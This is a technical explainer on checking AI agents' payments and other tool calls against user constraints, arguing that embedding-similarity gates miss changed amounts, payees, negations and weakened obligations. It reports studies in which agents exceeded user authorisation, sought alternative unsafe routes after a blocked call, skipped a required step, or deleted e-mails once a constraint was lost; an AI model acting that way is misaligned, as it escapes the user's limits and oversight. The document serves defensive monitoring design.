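# Checking an AI agent's actions against the amounts, destinations and permissions in its instructions

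## What counts as a constraint, and what a checker has to catch

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to act for a user, for example by sending e-mail, editing files, booking travel or moving money. A constraint is a condition on what the agent may do. Users state constraints in ordinary language, such as a maximum price or a named recipient, and organisations add written policies. A constraint checker is a program that compares the agent's actions with these constraints, preferably before the actions take effect. The errors it has to catch often change only a small part of an action's text. An agent can work on the right task with the right tool and still send ten times the intended amount, or send it to the wrong account.

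### The Lobstar Wilde transfer

On 22 February 2026 an agent named Lobstar Wilde gave away a cryptocurrency holding by mistake. Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had set it up days earlier with an X account and a wallet containing 50,000 dollars' worth of SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. Strangers then created a token called LOBSTAR in the agent's name and gave the agent 5 per cent of the supply (ForkLog, 2026). An X user asked the agent for 4 SOL, about 320 dollars, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent sent him its entire holding of LOBSTAR, about 52.4 million tokens.

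Pash, writing as pashpashpash, explained in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that the agent's session had crashed because of an over-long tool name, and that the new session had no record of the 5 per cent gift. The agent bought about 300 dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, checked its balance only afterwards, mistook its whole balance of 52 million for what it had just bought, and sent it. An X user called Branch, in a post reprinted by HodlFM (2026), claimed instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but got the decimal places wrong and sent 1,000 times as many. Pash ran the system, so he was in a better position to know. His version also explains why the agent sent its entire balance, which would be a coincidence if Branch were right.

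The published dollar values differ mostly because they reflect prices at different times. Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, valued the tokens at about $250,000 when the agent sent them, and the agent's own post gave the same figure. The recipient sold everything within about fifteen minutes and got only about $40,000 because the market was too thin to absorb the sale. The price later recovered, and the same tokens would have been worth more than $420,000. HodlFM and SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* give a value of about $441,000 at the time of the transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the agent's post and is probably a later price.

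The choice between the two explanations hardly matters to a checker, because both end in the same payment. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) classes the case as a payment outside the mandate and points out that a test of the amount or the recipient needs no finding about intent. But someone has to set the limit first, and Pash describes giving the agent money to do whatever it wanted with, without mentioning a cap.

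### Tool calls and similarity scores

Hua and colleagues split an agent into a language model and a harness, the surrounding program that handles the user's messages, temporary storage and tools. The model cannot move money by itself. It emits a tool call, a structured request with named arguments, and the harness runs it:

`pay(recipient="Anna Keller", amount=240.00, currency="EUR", from_account="household")`

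Almost everything that can go wrong here is in the arguments of a tool call. Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, call an argument "authority-bearing" if its value can change whom or what the call reaches, such as a recipient, a file path or a server address. They built 200 attacks that corrupt an argument. A check that matched the requested action to the tool, without reading the values, stopped none of them. A check that compared recipients, meeting participants, paths and server addresses with what the user had authorised stopped 126. The benchmark made this second check easier by giving it a correct list of authorised values, and none of the benchmark's four tools takes an amount of money.

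A cheaper kind of check works on the text as a whole. A trained model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. The usual score for comparing two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The score is 1 when the two lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

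Real embeddings have hundreds of entries or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a model assigned (3, 4) to "Pay Anna 400 euros", (4, 3) to "Pay Anna 4,000 euros" and (4, −3) to "Water the plants". Each vector has length 5, so the two payments score (3×4 + 4×3) / 25 = 0.96, while the first payment and the plants score (3×4 − 4×3) / 25 = 0. If the instruction were to pay Anna 400 euros, a similarity gate that passes any text scoring at least 0.80 against it would stop the plants but pass the tenfold overpayment. These numbers are invented, but real embeddings show the same weakness because the two payment sentences share their topic and nearly all their words.

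### Quantities, destinations and permissions

A constraint is separate from the goal it limits. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a sentence a side constraint if removing it changes the set of acceptable actions but not the task. Some constraints are hard for a program to check. Hua and colleagues contrast a ban on sending money to account 183509, where anyone can verify compliance from a payment record, with a ban on sending money to people the user dislikes, which requires interpretation.

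**Quantity.** A quantity constraint has a value, a unit, a comparison and a scope. "At most 400 euros per invoice" supplies all four. Changing the unit, comparison or scope changes the limit even if the number stays the same. After the Lobstar transfer, the agent posted that it had meant to give four dollars, but the stranger had asked for 4 SOL, which was worth about eighty times as much. Scope is the easiest part for users to leave out. A cap may apply to one payment, one task or a month, so Hua and colleagues keep a per-payment cap and a limit on cumulative amounts as separate rules. Counting also needs care. In the policy language that *Agenra* (2026) describes, a message with two recipient entries uses two permitted sends, even if both entries contain the same address.

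A **destination** is the place, account, recipient, file path or environment where an action takes effect, such as a test database rather than the live one. For a payment, the account the money leaves needs checking as much as the account it reaches. A destination can be genuine but wrong. In an example from Ameur and colleagues, a user asks for a summary to go to their manager, and the agent picks the legal team's address from the company directory. A check based only on whether the value came from a trusted source let through all 50 cases of this type. The value to check against can also be missing. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) derives the permitted payees in a banking test from the user's instruction, and the recipient check does nothing when the instruction yields no usable name.

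**Permission.** A permission constraint sets who may do what, up to what limit and under what condition. An agent may have the technical access to delete a file without having permission to delete it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks that left both an authorised and an unauthorised route open. Agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. On matched tasks, the rate was 17.9% where the overstep did direct harm and 20.8% where it did none, so a checker that looks only for harm would miss many violations. A mention in a document doesn't confer permission either. *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) notes that an e-mail address can be valid and appear in the agent's material, yet belong to nobody the user agreed to write to.

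### Small words with large effects

"Not" reverses a constraint, while "only" extends it to things the instruction doesn't name. "Pay from the household account" leaves other accounts unmentioned, but "pay only from the household account" rules them all out. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) puts "don't touch X" and "only modify X and Y" in one category, scope exclusion, which is reasonable for sorting instructions. A checker has to treat them differently, because anything the instruction doesn't name passes under "don't touch X" and fails under "only modify X and Y".

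A checker has to stop an action that breaks a "must". A "should" allows exceptions for a good reason, so the checker might let the action go ahead with a note, or ask the user. People often blur this distinction in everyday speech, and a polite "you should ask me first" may well be an order.

"Before" sets an order, so a checker needs the history as well as the current tool call to test it. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark of tool use under constraints, treats required order as a separate constraint type, alongside limits on the number of calls. An agent can violate an order constraint when part of the history is lost. Wang and colleagues told an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion but not to act until told. The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before the system condensed the conversation into a summary. Afterwards it deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100, and in 28 of those 30 the summary had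 dropped the constraint.

### A household payment as running example

The following instruction contains every kind of constraint in three sentences:

> Pay Anna Keller's March invoice, at most 400 euros, from the household account. Ask me before anything above 250. Do not touch savings.

The destination constraints are the payee (Anna Keller) and the account the money comes from. The quantity constraint is the cap of 400 euros. The permission constraints are that the agent must get the user's approval above 250 euros and may not use savings.

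If the payee, invoice and account are all correct, the outcome depends only on the amount. The checker should allow a payment of 250 euros or less, which is within the cap and needs no approval. A payment above 250 and up to 400 is within the cap but needs approval, so the checker should ask the user first. It should refuse anything above 400, which breaks the cap. These boundaries follow from the wording, since "at most 400" includes 400 and "above 250" excludes 250.

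An action has to meet every constraint, so the agent should not ask for approval to pay 450 euros. The rule "ask me before anything above 250" covers that amount, but approval under it doesn't lift the cap. A user who wants to pay 450 can revise the instruction.

Whoever writes the checker still has to settle some points or send them back to the user. If Anna's invoice is for 180 euros, a payment of 240 passes both numerical tests but is still wrong, because "pay the invoice" implies paying the invoice's own amount. An invoice of 380 euros paid in two transfers of 190 never triggers the question unless the checker applies the threshold to the invoice as a whole. It is also unclear whether looking up the savings balance counts as touching savings.

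Four wrong actions stay entirely on topic:

| Action | What it breaks | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Anna Keller 4,000 euros from the household account | The cap | Refuse |
| Pay Anna Kessler 240 euros from the household account | The payee | Refuse |
| Pay Anna Keller 240 euros from savings | The source account and the ban on savings | Refuse |
| Pay Anna Keller 320 euros from the household account without asking | The approval condition | Hold the payment and ask |

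In the last row, unlike the others, the user might well have said yes. *HINTBench* (2026) makes the same distinction. It classes booking a hotel when the user wanted a comparison as an unauthorised action, and booking one on request without confirming the final price as an authorised action with a missing step.

Each row shows a violation, which is an action that breaks a constraint. A contradiction is a conflict between statements, and it can exist before the agent does anything. If the user had added "use savings if the household account runs short", the instruction would have both forbidden and permitted the same transfer. An off-topic action, such as looking up train times, is unrelated to the invoice but may break no constraint. Similarity scores are suited to detecting off-topic actions like this one, but they give little help with the four payments.

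### Where a check can sit

A check on the instruction runs before the agent starts, so it can find the contradiction about savings, or a missing currency, while the user is still there to answer. But it cannot determine which values the agent will eventually use.

A check on the plan covers the order of steps, such as whether the agent asks the user before making a 320-euro payment. *Soteria* (2026) verifies a plan in advance, then uses a guard to check each call against it. In one worked example, the model tried to skip a required check during a cancellation. The guard blocked the call and returned a list of the available actions, and the model went back to the proper order.

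The tool call is the natural place to check the household rules, because the amount, payee and account are final but the money has not yet moved. The check can do more than allow or block a call. Qin and colleagues' guard can also log, ask, inspect or isolate. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models that found another unsafe route after a direct violation had failed, so the check has to cover every tool that can produce the same effect as the blocked call.

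After a call executes, a checker can compare the result, such as the sum the bank debited, with what the call was supposed to do. Soteria tests a condition at this point and halts if the condition fails. Hua and colleagues' system works only from the log and pays the user out of the provider's deposit when a logged action breaks a promised rule. It detected a violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained one. This rose to 79.8% after they changed two of the three test set-ups to log approvals and similar facts as structured data. Such a check can support a claim for compensation or halt the next step, but it comes too late to stop an irreversible transfer.

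## Why embeddings miss changed amounts, places and permissions

A similarity gate can sit at any of these points, and it appeals to developers because it needs only a reference text and a threshold, with no rules to write. It tends to miss wrong payments like the four in the household example because of how embedding models are built and trained.

### From words to one vector

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. The embedding model gives each token a starting vector and adds information about its position. It then passes the vectors through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector according to the others, so that "bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "invoice". A pooling step then reduces the token vectors to a single vector for the whole text, often by averaging them. Some models instead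 keep the vector of one token, such as a marker at the start of every text.

If a model only averaged token vectors, small edits would barely change a sentence's embedding. Suppose every token vector had length 1 and was at right angles to all the others. Two ten-token sentences that differ in one token would then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, and two twenty-token sentences 19/20. "From savings to household" and "from household to savings" would score exactly 1 because they contain the same tokens. Real models can do better because the layers before the pooling step can let "not" alter the vectors of all the words around it, and position information separates the two transfers. The design allows a single digit to have a large effect on the final vector, but whether it does depends on the training.

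Most current embedding models learn by contrastive training. Developers collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, and adjust the model until partners score high and other texts score low. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, use a common form of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a text $q$, its partner $p^+$ and a set of other texts $p^-$, it is

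$$L(q)=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,p^+)}}{e^{s(q,p^+)}+\sum_{p^-}e^{s(q,p^-)}}$$

where $s$ is the cosine similarity, which implementations usually multiply by a constant such as 20. In the ordinary version the other texts are the partners of other examples, drawn at random.

Suppose $q$ is "Pay Anna 400 euros", its partner is "Send Anna EUR 400", and their similarity is 0.90. If the only other text is "Water the plants", with a similarity to $q$ of 0.10, the loss is about 0.0000001, and training has almost nothing left to improve. If the other text were "Pay Anna 4,000 euros", with a similarity of 0.96, the loss would be about 1.46, and training would push the embeddings of the 400-euro and 4,000-euro payments apart. But a random draw almost never contains such a near-copy, so a model can bring the loss close to zero by encoding the topic without distinguishing the amounts.

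Truong and colleagues trace the problem to the underlying idea that a word's meaning can be learned from the words around it. Opposites tend to appear near the same words, so they get similar vectors. The same is presumably true of amounts such as 400 and 4,000.

Developers test similarity scores against human ratings, which also favour topic. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) describes a standard benchmark that, when converted to a scale from 0 to 1, gives 0.6 to two texts that are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would still give the payment of 4,000 euros a fairly high score, which would be correct under the benchmark.

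The problem is also severe in long texts. In *SAGE*, Goel, Lee and Ramchandran (2025) made three kinds of variant of academic papers, legislation and news articles: cosmetic changes such as typos, changes of meaning such as negations, and summaries. A model succeeded on a document if it rated the cosmetic variant most similar to the original, the summary next and the changed meaning least similar. The best of five commercial models succeeded on 32% of documents, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small on 1%. A plain count of changed characters reached 33%. The test is harsh, since a long article with one false statement shares more with the original than a summary does. That ordering is acceptable for search but not for a checker that has to find the false statement.

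### Amounts

Numbers pose a further problem because the model receives a number's spelling and has to learn its size. The tokeniser may split "1,100" into "1", a comma and "100", and some recent tokenisers split every number into single digits. Levenshtein distance measures differences in spelling by counting the fewest single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. It is 1 between 400 and 4000 and 3 between 400 and 399, so a tenfold overpayment is closer in spelling to the instructed amount than an underpayment of one euro.

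Embedding similarity seems to depend largely on spelling. In September 2026, Opitz and Michail tested 24 models in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, using phrases that give a length, mass, volume or time, such as "5 meters". Measurements make a good test because there is only one right answer. For example, 2 meters is closer to 2.5 meters than to 7. For each measurement, they ranked the others by embedding similarity and compared this ranking with the true one.

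Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. On a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is guessing, the 24 models averaged 35.8 and the best reached 50.3. The average model therefore put 68% of pairs in the right order, against 50% for guessing. Models did somewhat better on ranges up to 100,000 than on 0 to 10, so a tenfold error may be easier to detect than a small one. Size did not help much. The three versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 embedding model, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, scored 38.4, 39.5 and 37.2.

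In both models that Opitz and Michail examined in detail, the embedding of 2.5 metres was closer to that of 7.5 metres than to that of 3 metres, and the same happened with kilograms, litres and seconds. The reason may be that 2.5 and 7.5 are spelled alike. To test this, Opitz and Michail drew 50 random whole numbers and 50 random decimals between −1,000 and 1,000 and checked whether embedding similarity followed spelling or numerical closeness. It followed spelling more strongly in 19 of the 24 models, and in all 24 when only pairs of whole numbers were compared. The most lopsided case was Google's embeddinggemma-300m, whose correlation over all pairs was 51.6 with spelling and 3.3 with numerical closeness.

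The models also did poorly when the same value was written in different ways. One of the two gave the word "one" a high similarity to both 1 and 0, and neither reliably matched lengths in metres with their equivalents in centimetres. An explicit rule gets that conversion right every time.

These phrases had no sentence around them. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested numbers in financial sentences, which is closer to a checker's work. Its dataset, EmbedNum-1K, has 1,000 triples, each with a question and two answers that differ only in a number. For example, one question asks who owns over 15% of a company. One answer gives an investor a 20% stake, and the other gives a 5% stake. A model gets the triple right if its embedding of the question is closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one. The researchers also rewrote the triples in 17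 other number formats.

Thirteen models averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. They averaged exactly 50% on four-digit integers and did best, at 62%, on numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8. Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2 got 74% right on numbers like these but 49% on four-digit integers. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, compared with 51% for older designs. With 1,000 triples, chance alone can easily move a model's score by one or two percentage points, so most of the differences between models on three- and four-digit numbers, the kind found on invoices, are not meaningful.

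Deng and colleagues also found that the models did much better on questions asking for a value above a threshold than on those asking for one below it. A model that scored the larger number higher whatever the question would produce this pattern. This is a problem for checking spending limits, because "at most 400 euros" asks for a value below a threshold.

Writing numbers out as words helped most models, but only slightly, so the tokeniser can't fully explain why embeddings miss changed numbers. Removing the surrounding text helped more generally. One test put every number from 1 to 1,000 into the same sentence about a shareholding and compared neighbouring numbers. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the similarities bunched just below 1, while the bare numbers were easier to tell apart. Neighbouring numbers should score high anyway, but the difference between the two results shows that the words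 around a number account for most of the vector. Training on financial text made no clear difference, as a version of one model that its developers had adapted to finance did no better than the original.

### Destinations

The evidence on destinations is thinner than on amounts, and less of it involves anything like a payment. The closest tests swap the participants in a sentence. *Sentence Smith*, by Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), is a program that turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes the graph by a fixed rule, and generates a new sentence from it. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" becomes "The tiger bites the snake". Li and colleagues kept a new sentence only if a separate model was more than 90% confident that it contradicted the original. Two people then checked a sample of 200 and agreed that the meaning had changed in nearly every case.

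Each test compares the altered sentence with a true paraphrase, such as "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent". An embedding model fails if the altered sentence scores at least as high as the paraphrase. Across 29 models, the failure rate was 20.8% for role swaps, 10.3% for removed details, and 8.7% for words replaced with more general ones, such as "snake" with "animal".

A failure rate of one in five understates the problem for a similarity gate. If a paraphrase scores 0.95 and the swapped sentence 0.93, the model passes this test, but a gate with a threshold of 0.80 lets both through. Measuring how often that happens requires a test at the deployed threshold.

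The models also did much worse when the true paraphrases used freer wording. The widely used all-MiniLM-L12-v2 fell from 0.92 on close paraphrases to 0.56 on free ones, on a combined score from 0 to 1. Agents and users rarely describe an action in the same words, so a correct payment described in new words can easily score below a wrong one that repeats the user's wording.

These swaps change who acts on whom. If a user asks an agent to move 200 euros from savings to the household account and it moves the money the other way, that is a related but different error, and models could do better or worse on it.

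Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025) partly tested the effect of changed names in *What is in a name?*. They took short plot summaries of films and books, replaced all the names of people and countries with random ones, twenty times per summary, and compared the versions with each other. The mean similarity ranged from 0.68 to 0.89 across 14 models, although the plots were identical, so names do affect the score, sometimes by a good deal. But a summary can mention its characters many times, and every name was changed at once. Writing "Anna Kessler" instead of "Anna Keller" replaces one letter and adds another in a single surname. The experiment provides little evidence about whether that would change the score at all.

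The same paper gives an example with three short stories. In the first, Alejandro examines an injured bird and feeds it. In the second, Jelani does the same, but the story is worded differently. In the third, Alejandro tracks an injured bird and eats it. In 13 of the 14 models, the embeddings of the two Alejandro stories are more similar than those of the two stories in which the bird is fed. The paper attributes this to the shared name, but the Alejandro stories also share more of their other words, so the example can't separate the two causes. Either explanation is worrying for a checker, because the shared name or wording outweighed the opposite action.

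Manchanda and Shivaswamy want to compare themes, so they treat the influence of names as a bias and delete the names before computing the embedding. That is sensible for their purpose, but in a payment checker it would turn the payments to Keller and Kessler into the same text. Anyone who reuses an embedding pipeline from a search system should check whether it strips names or other identifiers before embedding the text.

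Many destinations are account numbers, file paths or server addresses rather than names. These consist largely of digits and fragments of text, so the results on numbers probably apply to them better than the results on names do.

### Permissions

The evidence on permissions is mostly about negation. Cao used a program to add or remove "not" in sentences from the similarity benchmark, then tested eight general-purpose embedding models. The similarity between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1, and a true paraphrase scored higher than the negation in only 77% of cases. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a widely used model, gte-base-en-v1.5, gave a close paraphrase 0.82 and the negated headline 0.94. Li and colleagues found similar results with their generated sentences. The altered sentence scored at least as high as the paraphrase in 29.2% of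 negations, and in 31.0% of cases where an opposite replaced a word, as "forbidden" might replace "allowed".

Training can improve this considerably. Truong and colleagues took about 31,000 ordinary sentences and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, write four negated versions of each and two hedged versions, which weaken the statement with a word or phrase such as "probably". They then trained an existing model, MPNet, with the loss given above. The hedged versions served as partners and the negated versions as the texts to push away, which supplied the near-copies that random draws lack.

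They tested the trained model on NevIR, a search benchmark in which two queries and two documents differ by a negation. A model has to rank the documents correctly for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. The original MPNet succeeded 8.1% of the time, worse than guessing, because a model that is barely affected by the negation puts the same document first for both queries and so gets one of them wrong. After training, it succeeded 40.6% of the time. Its average score over four negation benchmarks rose from 32.1 to 54.2.

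The change that produced this gain also lowered the model's score on ordinary search from 43.1 to 35.8, though its average over 56 general datasets fell by less than two points. Someone who needs both abilities might run two models, keeping the original for search.

Training on negation doesn't reliably help with every kind of prohibition. One of the four benchmarks uses exclusions of the form "apart from this film, what else...", which resemble "use any account except savings". The new model got 73.1% of these right, up from 69.3%, where guessing would get 50%. An earlier model that other researchers trained on simpler negations got 46.8%, less than the MPNet model they started from.

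Hedging is a matter of degree, and training also changed its scores in the intended direction. The original MPNet gave "Global warming is real" a similarity of 0.81 to "Global warming is a hoax" and 0.78 to a sentence stating that there is no doubt about it. After training, the first score fell to 0.39 and the second rose to 0.85.

For permissions, though, the treatment of hedges may do harm. The benchmarks cover words like "might" and "certainly", which express how sure a speaker is, but not the difference between "the agent must ask" and "the agent may ask", which is about obligation. The list of hedging words used in training includes "must", "may" and "should", and the training moves the embedding of a sentence with any of these closer to that of the plain statement. A model trained this way could become less sensitive to the strength of an obligation. This is a guess based on the training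 method, and it would be easy to test.

### Whether the information is missing or only underweighted

All these tests measure the cosine, so they may miss information that the embedding contains. The cosine gives every entry of the vectors the same weight. If only a few entries recorded the amount, hundreds of others could mask a difference in them, but a method that gave those few more weight could still recover the amount.

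This objection has little support for measurements. Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe to predict how far apart two measurements are. The probe is a simple model that takes a weighted sum of the differences between the entries of the two embeddings. On measurements held back from training, it raised the average Kendall's tau from 33.4 to 36.4. One model, e5-large-v2, gained 12 points, but some others got worse, and none exceeded 52. This rules out reweighting the entries as an easy fix, though the embeddings may still hold the information in a more complicated form that a linear probe can miss.

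Deng and colleagues also trained a probe to read numbers from whole sentences, but their results are unusable as published. They report adjusted R² values between 1.01 and 4.98, and a meaningful value cannot exceed 1. The usual formula produces values above 1 when the vectors have more entries than there are test sentences, as they do here, and a higher value then means a worse fit.

Negation is different. Cao measured how much each entry contributed to the lead of a true paraphrase over a negated sentence, and gave the most useful entries more weight. For an average contribution $\bar v^k$ of entry $k$, the weight is

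$$w^k=\frac{e^{a\bar v^k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v^i}}$$

where a larger $a$ concentrates the weight on fewer entries. The embedding model itself stays as it was. On a three-way choice that mixes negations with opposites, where guessing gets 33%, the eight models averaged 59%. Weights learned from only 200 examples raised this to 74%. So the vectors did contain information about negation that the plain cosine wasted. But the right weights depend on the kind of negation: weights learned from sentences with a simple "not" added only about 2 points on the mixed test.

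Alshehri, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Logic*, looked for the same thing in models that compare texts with images, such as CLIP, the best known. These models turn a caption and a picture into vectors of the same kind and score how well they match. The paper's scores are AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct item ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5. For queries of the form "no dog", CLIP scored 0.11, so it ranked a picture with a dog above a picture without one about 89% of the time. Variants trained to handle negation or word order scored between 0.09 and 0.19.

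The text vectors still contained a usable signal. Alshehri and colleagues subtracted the vector for an object from the vector for the same object preceded by "not". The difference pointed in a similar direction for different objects, with a cosine of 0.62. This direction on its own ranked the pictures with an AUROC of 0.70, but in the full score the evidence for "dog" outweighed it. Amplifying the signal raised the result for "no dog" to about 0.66. For "neither a dog nor a cat", the signal pointed the wrong way, so amplifying it could not help.

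The remedy that worked best handled negation outside the vector. The model only estimated the probability $p$ that a dog was in the picture, and $1-p$ was computed separately, which scored 0.89. The experiment used pictures, so the figures don't transfer to payment instructions, but the method does. A model supplies evidence about one thing at a time, and a program applies the "not".

The best evidence that embeddings keep details comes from attempts to turn them back into text. In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and another to revise the guess, up to five times, by comparing its embedding with the original embedding. On texts of 60 to 80 characters embedded with text-embedding-3-small, this recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health instructions exactly, apart from capitals and spacing.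 Elaasar and Lopes also cite a 2023 attack of this kind that recovered 92% of 32-token texts.

An exact recovery includes every digit and name in the text, so at least some embeddings must hold them. Elaasar and Lopes did not measure the recovery of numbers or names separately, so it is unclear how often this happens. Some of the success may also come from guessing common phrases, such as "What are the symptoms of". Knowing ordinary English doesn't help in guessing whether an invoice was for 400 euros or 460.

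The objection is therefore partly right. Cosine similarity loses information that the embedding contains, certainly about negation and probably about some amounts and names. But a checker gains little by recovering that information from the embedding, because it can read the amount, the payee and the account directly from the tool call. Recovery is more useful to an attacker who has stolen a database of embeddings and has no other way to learn what the texts said.

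## Testing a similarity gate before relying on it

A developer can ship a similarity gate without learning how it handles a reversed instruction, because the usual tests don't include one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, read the test suites of four agent software components and found no case where two texts share their wording but call for opposite decisions. Frias then built such cases and ran them on a production system, whose gate missed every altered instruction.

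### Gates in use and their thresholds

The audit covers four kinds of similarity gate, which do different jobs.

| Gate | What it compares | Threshold | Effect of a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift guard | A rewritten instruction with the original | 0.60 | The agent follows the altered instruction |
| Semantic cache | A new question with questions already answered | 0.80 | The user gets the answer to a different question |
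| Duplicate filter | Documents with one another | 0.95 | The filter drops a document that disagrees |
| Answer grader | An answer with a reference answer | 0.80 | A wrong answer passes |

The production system's drift guard measures drift as 1 minus the cosine and fires when drift exceeds 0.4. The other values are defaults or typical settings in widely used software, such as LangChain's *EmbeddingsRedundantFilter*, which removes duplicate documents. Frias also searched public code by keyword, opened 11 of 36 candidates and found nine real gates, with thresholds from 0.30 to 0.95. Some spread is reasonable because different embedding models produce different ranges of scores, but this also means that a threshold copied from one system to another may represent a different degree of similarity.

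Some of the suppliers acknowledge the weakness. *Embedding Similarity Evaluator*, LlamaIndex's guide to its answer grader, compares "The sky is yellow" with "The sky is blue". The pair scores 0.918 and passes, and the guide warns that a high score doesn't mean the answer is correct. GPTCache's *How to better configure your cache* (2023) describes the open-source cache's vector-distance check as "simple, fast, but not very accurate".

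Raising the similarity threshold made little difference to the quality of cached answers in *Impact and benchmarks*, a test on 63,796 chatbot queries by AWS, Amazon's cloud division. Cached answers were accurate 91.2% of the time at a threshold of 0.75 and 92.1% of the time at 0.99, while the share of queries that the cache could answer fell from 90.3% to 23.5%. However, AWS's *Best practices* for the semantic cache it sells recommend 0.95 for medical, legal and financial applications and rate the risk to quality at that threshold as "very low".

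Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, got a similar result on the same query collection with a different embedding model. At a similarity threshold of 0.80, the cache gave a wrong answer to 11.4% of all requests, and at 0.99 to 2.7%. Most of that improvement came from answering fewer requests, since the share of served answers that were wrong fell only from 11.4% to 7.4%. On short search queries, that share fell from 40% to 13%. The true figures are probably lower, because a human check found errors in the benchmark's labels for very similar questions.

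Averages like these also hide the cases that matter most for constraint checking. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) ran 10,000 distinct synthetic shopping requests through several caches. Every time GPTCache found a match, it returned the wrong stored response.

### The drift guard that never fired

A drift guard should fire when an agent rewrites its instructions, perhaps to shorten a long conversation, and changes their meaning. Frias tested the production guard on 56 rewrites that broke the original instruction and 15 that preserved it, and it fired on none of them. The guard fires when the similarity score falls below 0.60, but the broken rewrites scored between 0.832 and 0.9997. One changed "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" to "Administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. That is above even the 0.95 threshold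 AWS recommends for medical use, though scores from different embedding models aren't strictly comparable.

Changing the threshold would not have fixed the guard, because the faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, well inside the range of the broken ones. Frias measured the guard's performance with balanced accuracy, the average of the share of broken rewrites stopped and the share of faithful rewrites passed. A gate that passes everything gets 0.5. The guard reached only 0.573, even with the threshold tuned on the test cases themselves.

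The rewrites came from two sets. The development set, from the project itself, had 26 broken rewrites and 5 faithful ones. A separate session of a language model, which saw neither the project's texts nor its code, wrote a held-out set of 30 and 10. The table gives the AUROC for ranking faithful rewrites above broken ones, by kind of change:

| Change | Development set | Held-out set |
|---|---|---|
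| Weakened obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

In the development set, every weakened obligation scored higher than every faithful rewrite. Each of these figures is based on only a few rewrites, so the exact order could change with new examples. But the gate did badly on quantities and obligations in both sets, and these are central to a spending rule. The poor result for quantities is also consistent with the laboratory tests of number encoding.

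Other tests differ on which changes are hardest to detect. In Sentence Smith, the program that alters sentences by rule, embedding models failed more often on negations than on swapped roles. *ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) extended that program to more than 275 languages by testing whether a foreign sentence scores closer to its English original or to an altered version. Negation was the easiest change to detect in all three of its text collections. A developer therefore can't assume that results for negation will also hold for amounts or destinations.

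A result of 0 out of 56 also puts a limit on how good the guard could be. If the cases were independent and the guard caught a share $p$ of such rewrites, it would miss all 56 with probability $(1-p)^{56}$. The largest $p$ that leaves this probability at 5% is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/56}\approx 0.052$$

so the result would rule out a detection rate above about 5%, at 95% confidence. But the cases are not independent. They share one project's style of short software and clinical instructions, one model generated them under one operator, and a guard that misses one "must" changed to "should" will probably miss the next. If the 56 cases carried only as much information as ten independent ones, the bound would rise to 26%. The scores themselves are better evidence than the count, since even the lowest was 0.23 above the firing line.

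### Word overlap as a confounder

Part of the problem is that people can usually reverse an instruction by changing one or two words, but tend to replace most of the words when they restate it faithfully. Frias measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in either. "Pay Anna at most 400 euros" and "Pay Anna at least 400 euros" share five of seven words, which gives 0.71. "The transfer to Keller may not exceed EUR 400" keeps the limit but shares only "400" with the original, which gives 0.07. In the audit's texts, the natural reversals averaged about 0.72 and the full restatements about 0.06.

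Word overlap is a confounder, meaning that it varies along with the factor under test. If all the reversals in a test set keep the original wording and all the faithful texts depart from it, a model that responds only to wording will rank every reversal above every faithful text. A model that also responds to meaning may do the same if wording affects its scores more, in which case the test can't distinguish the two models.

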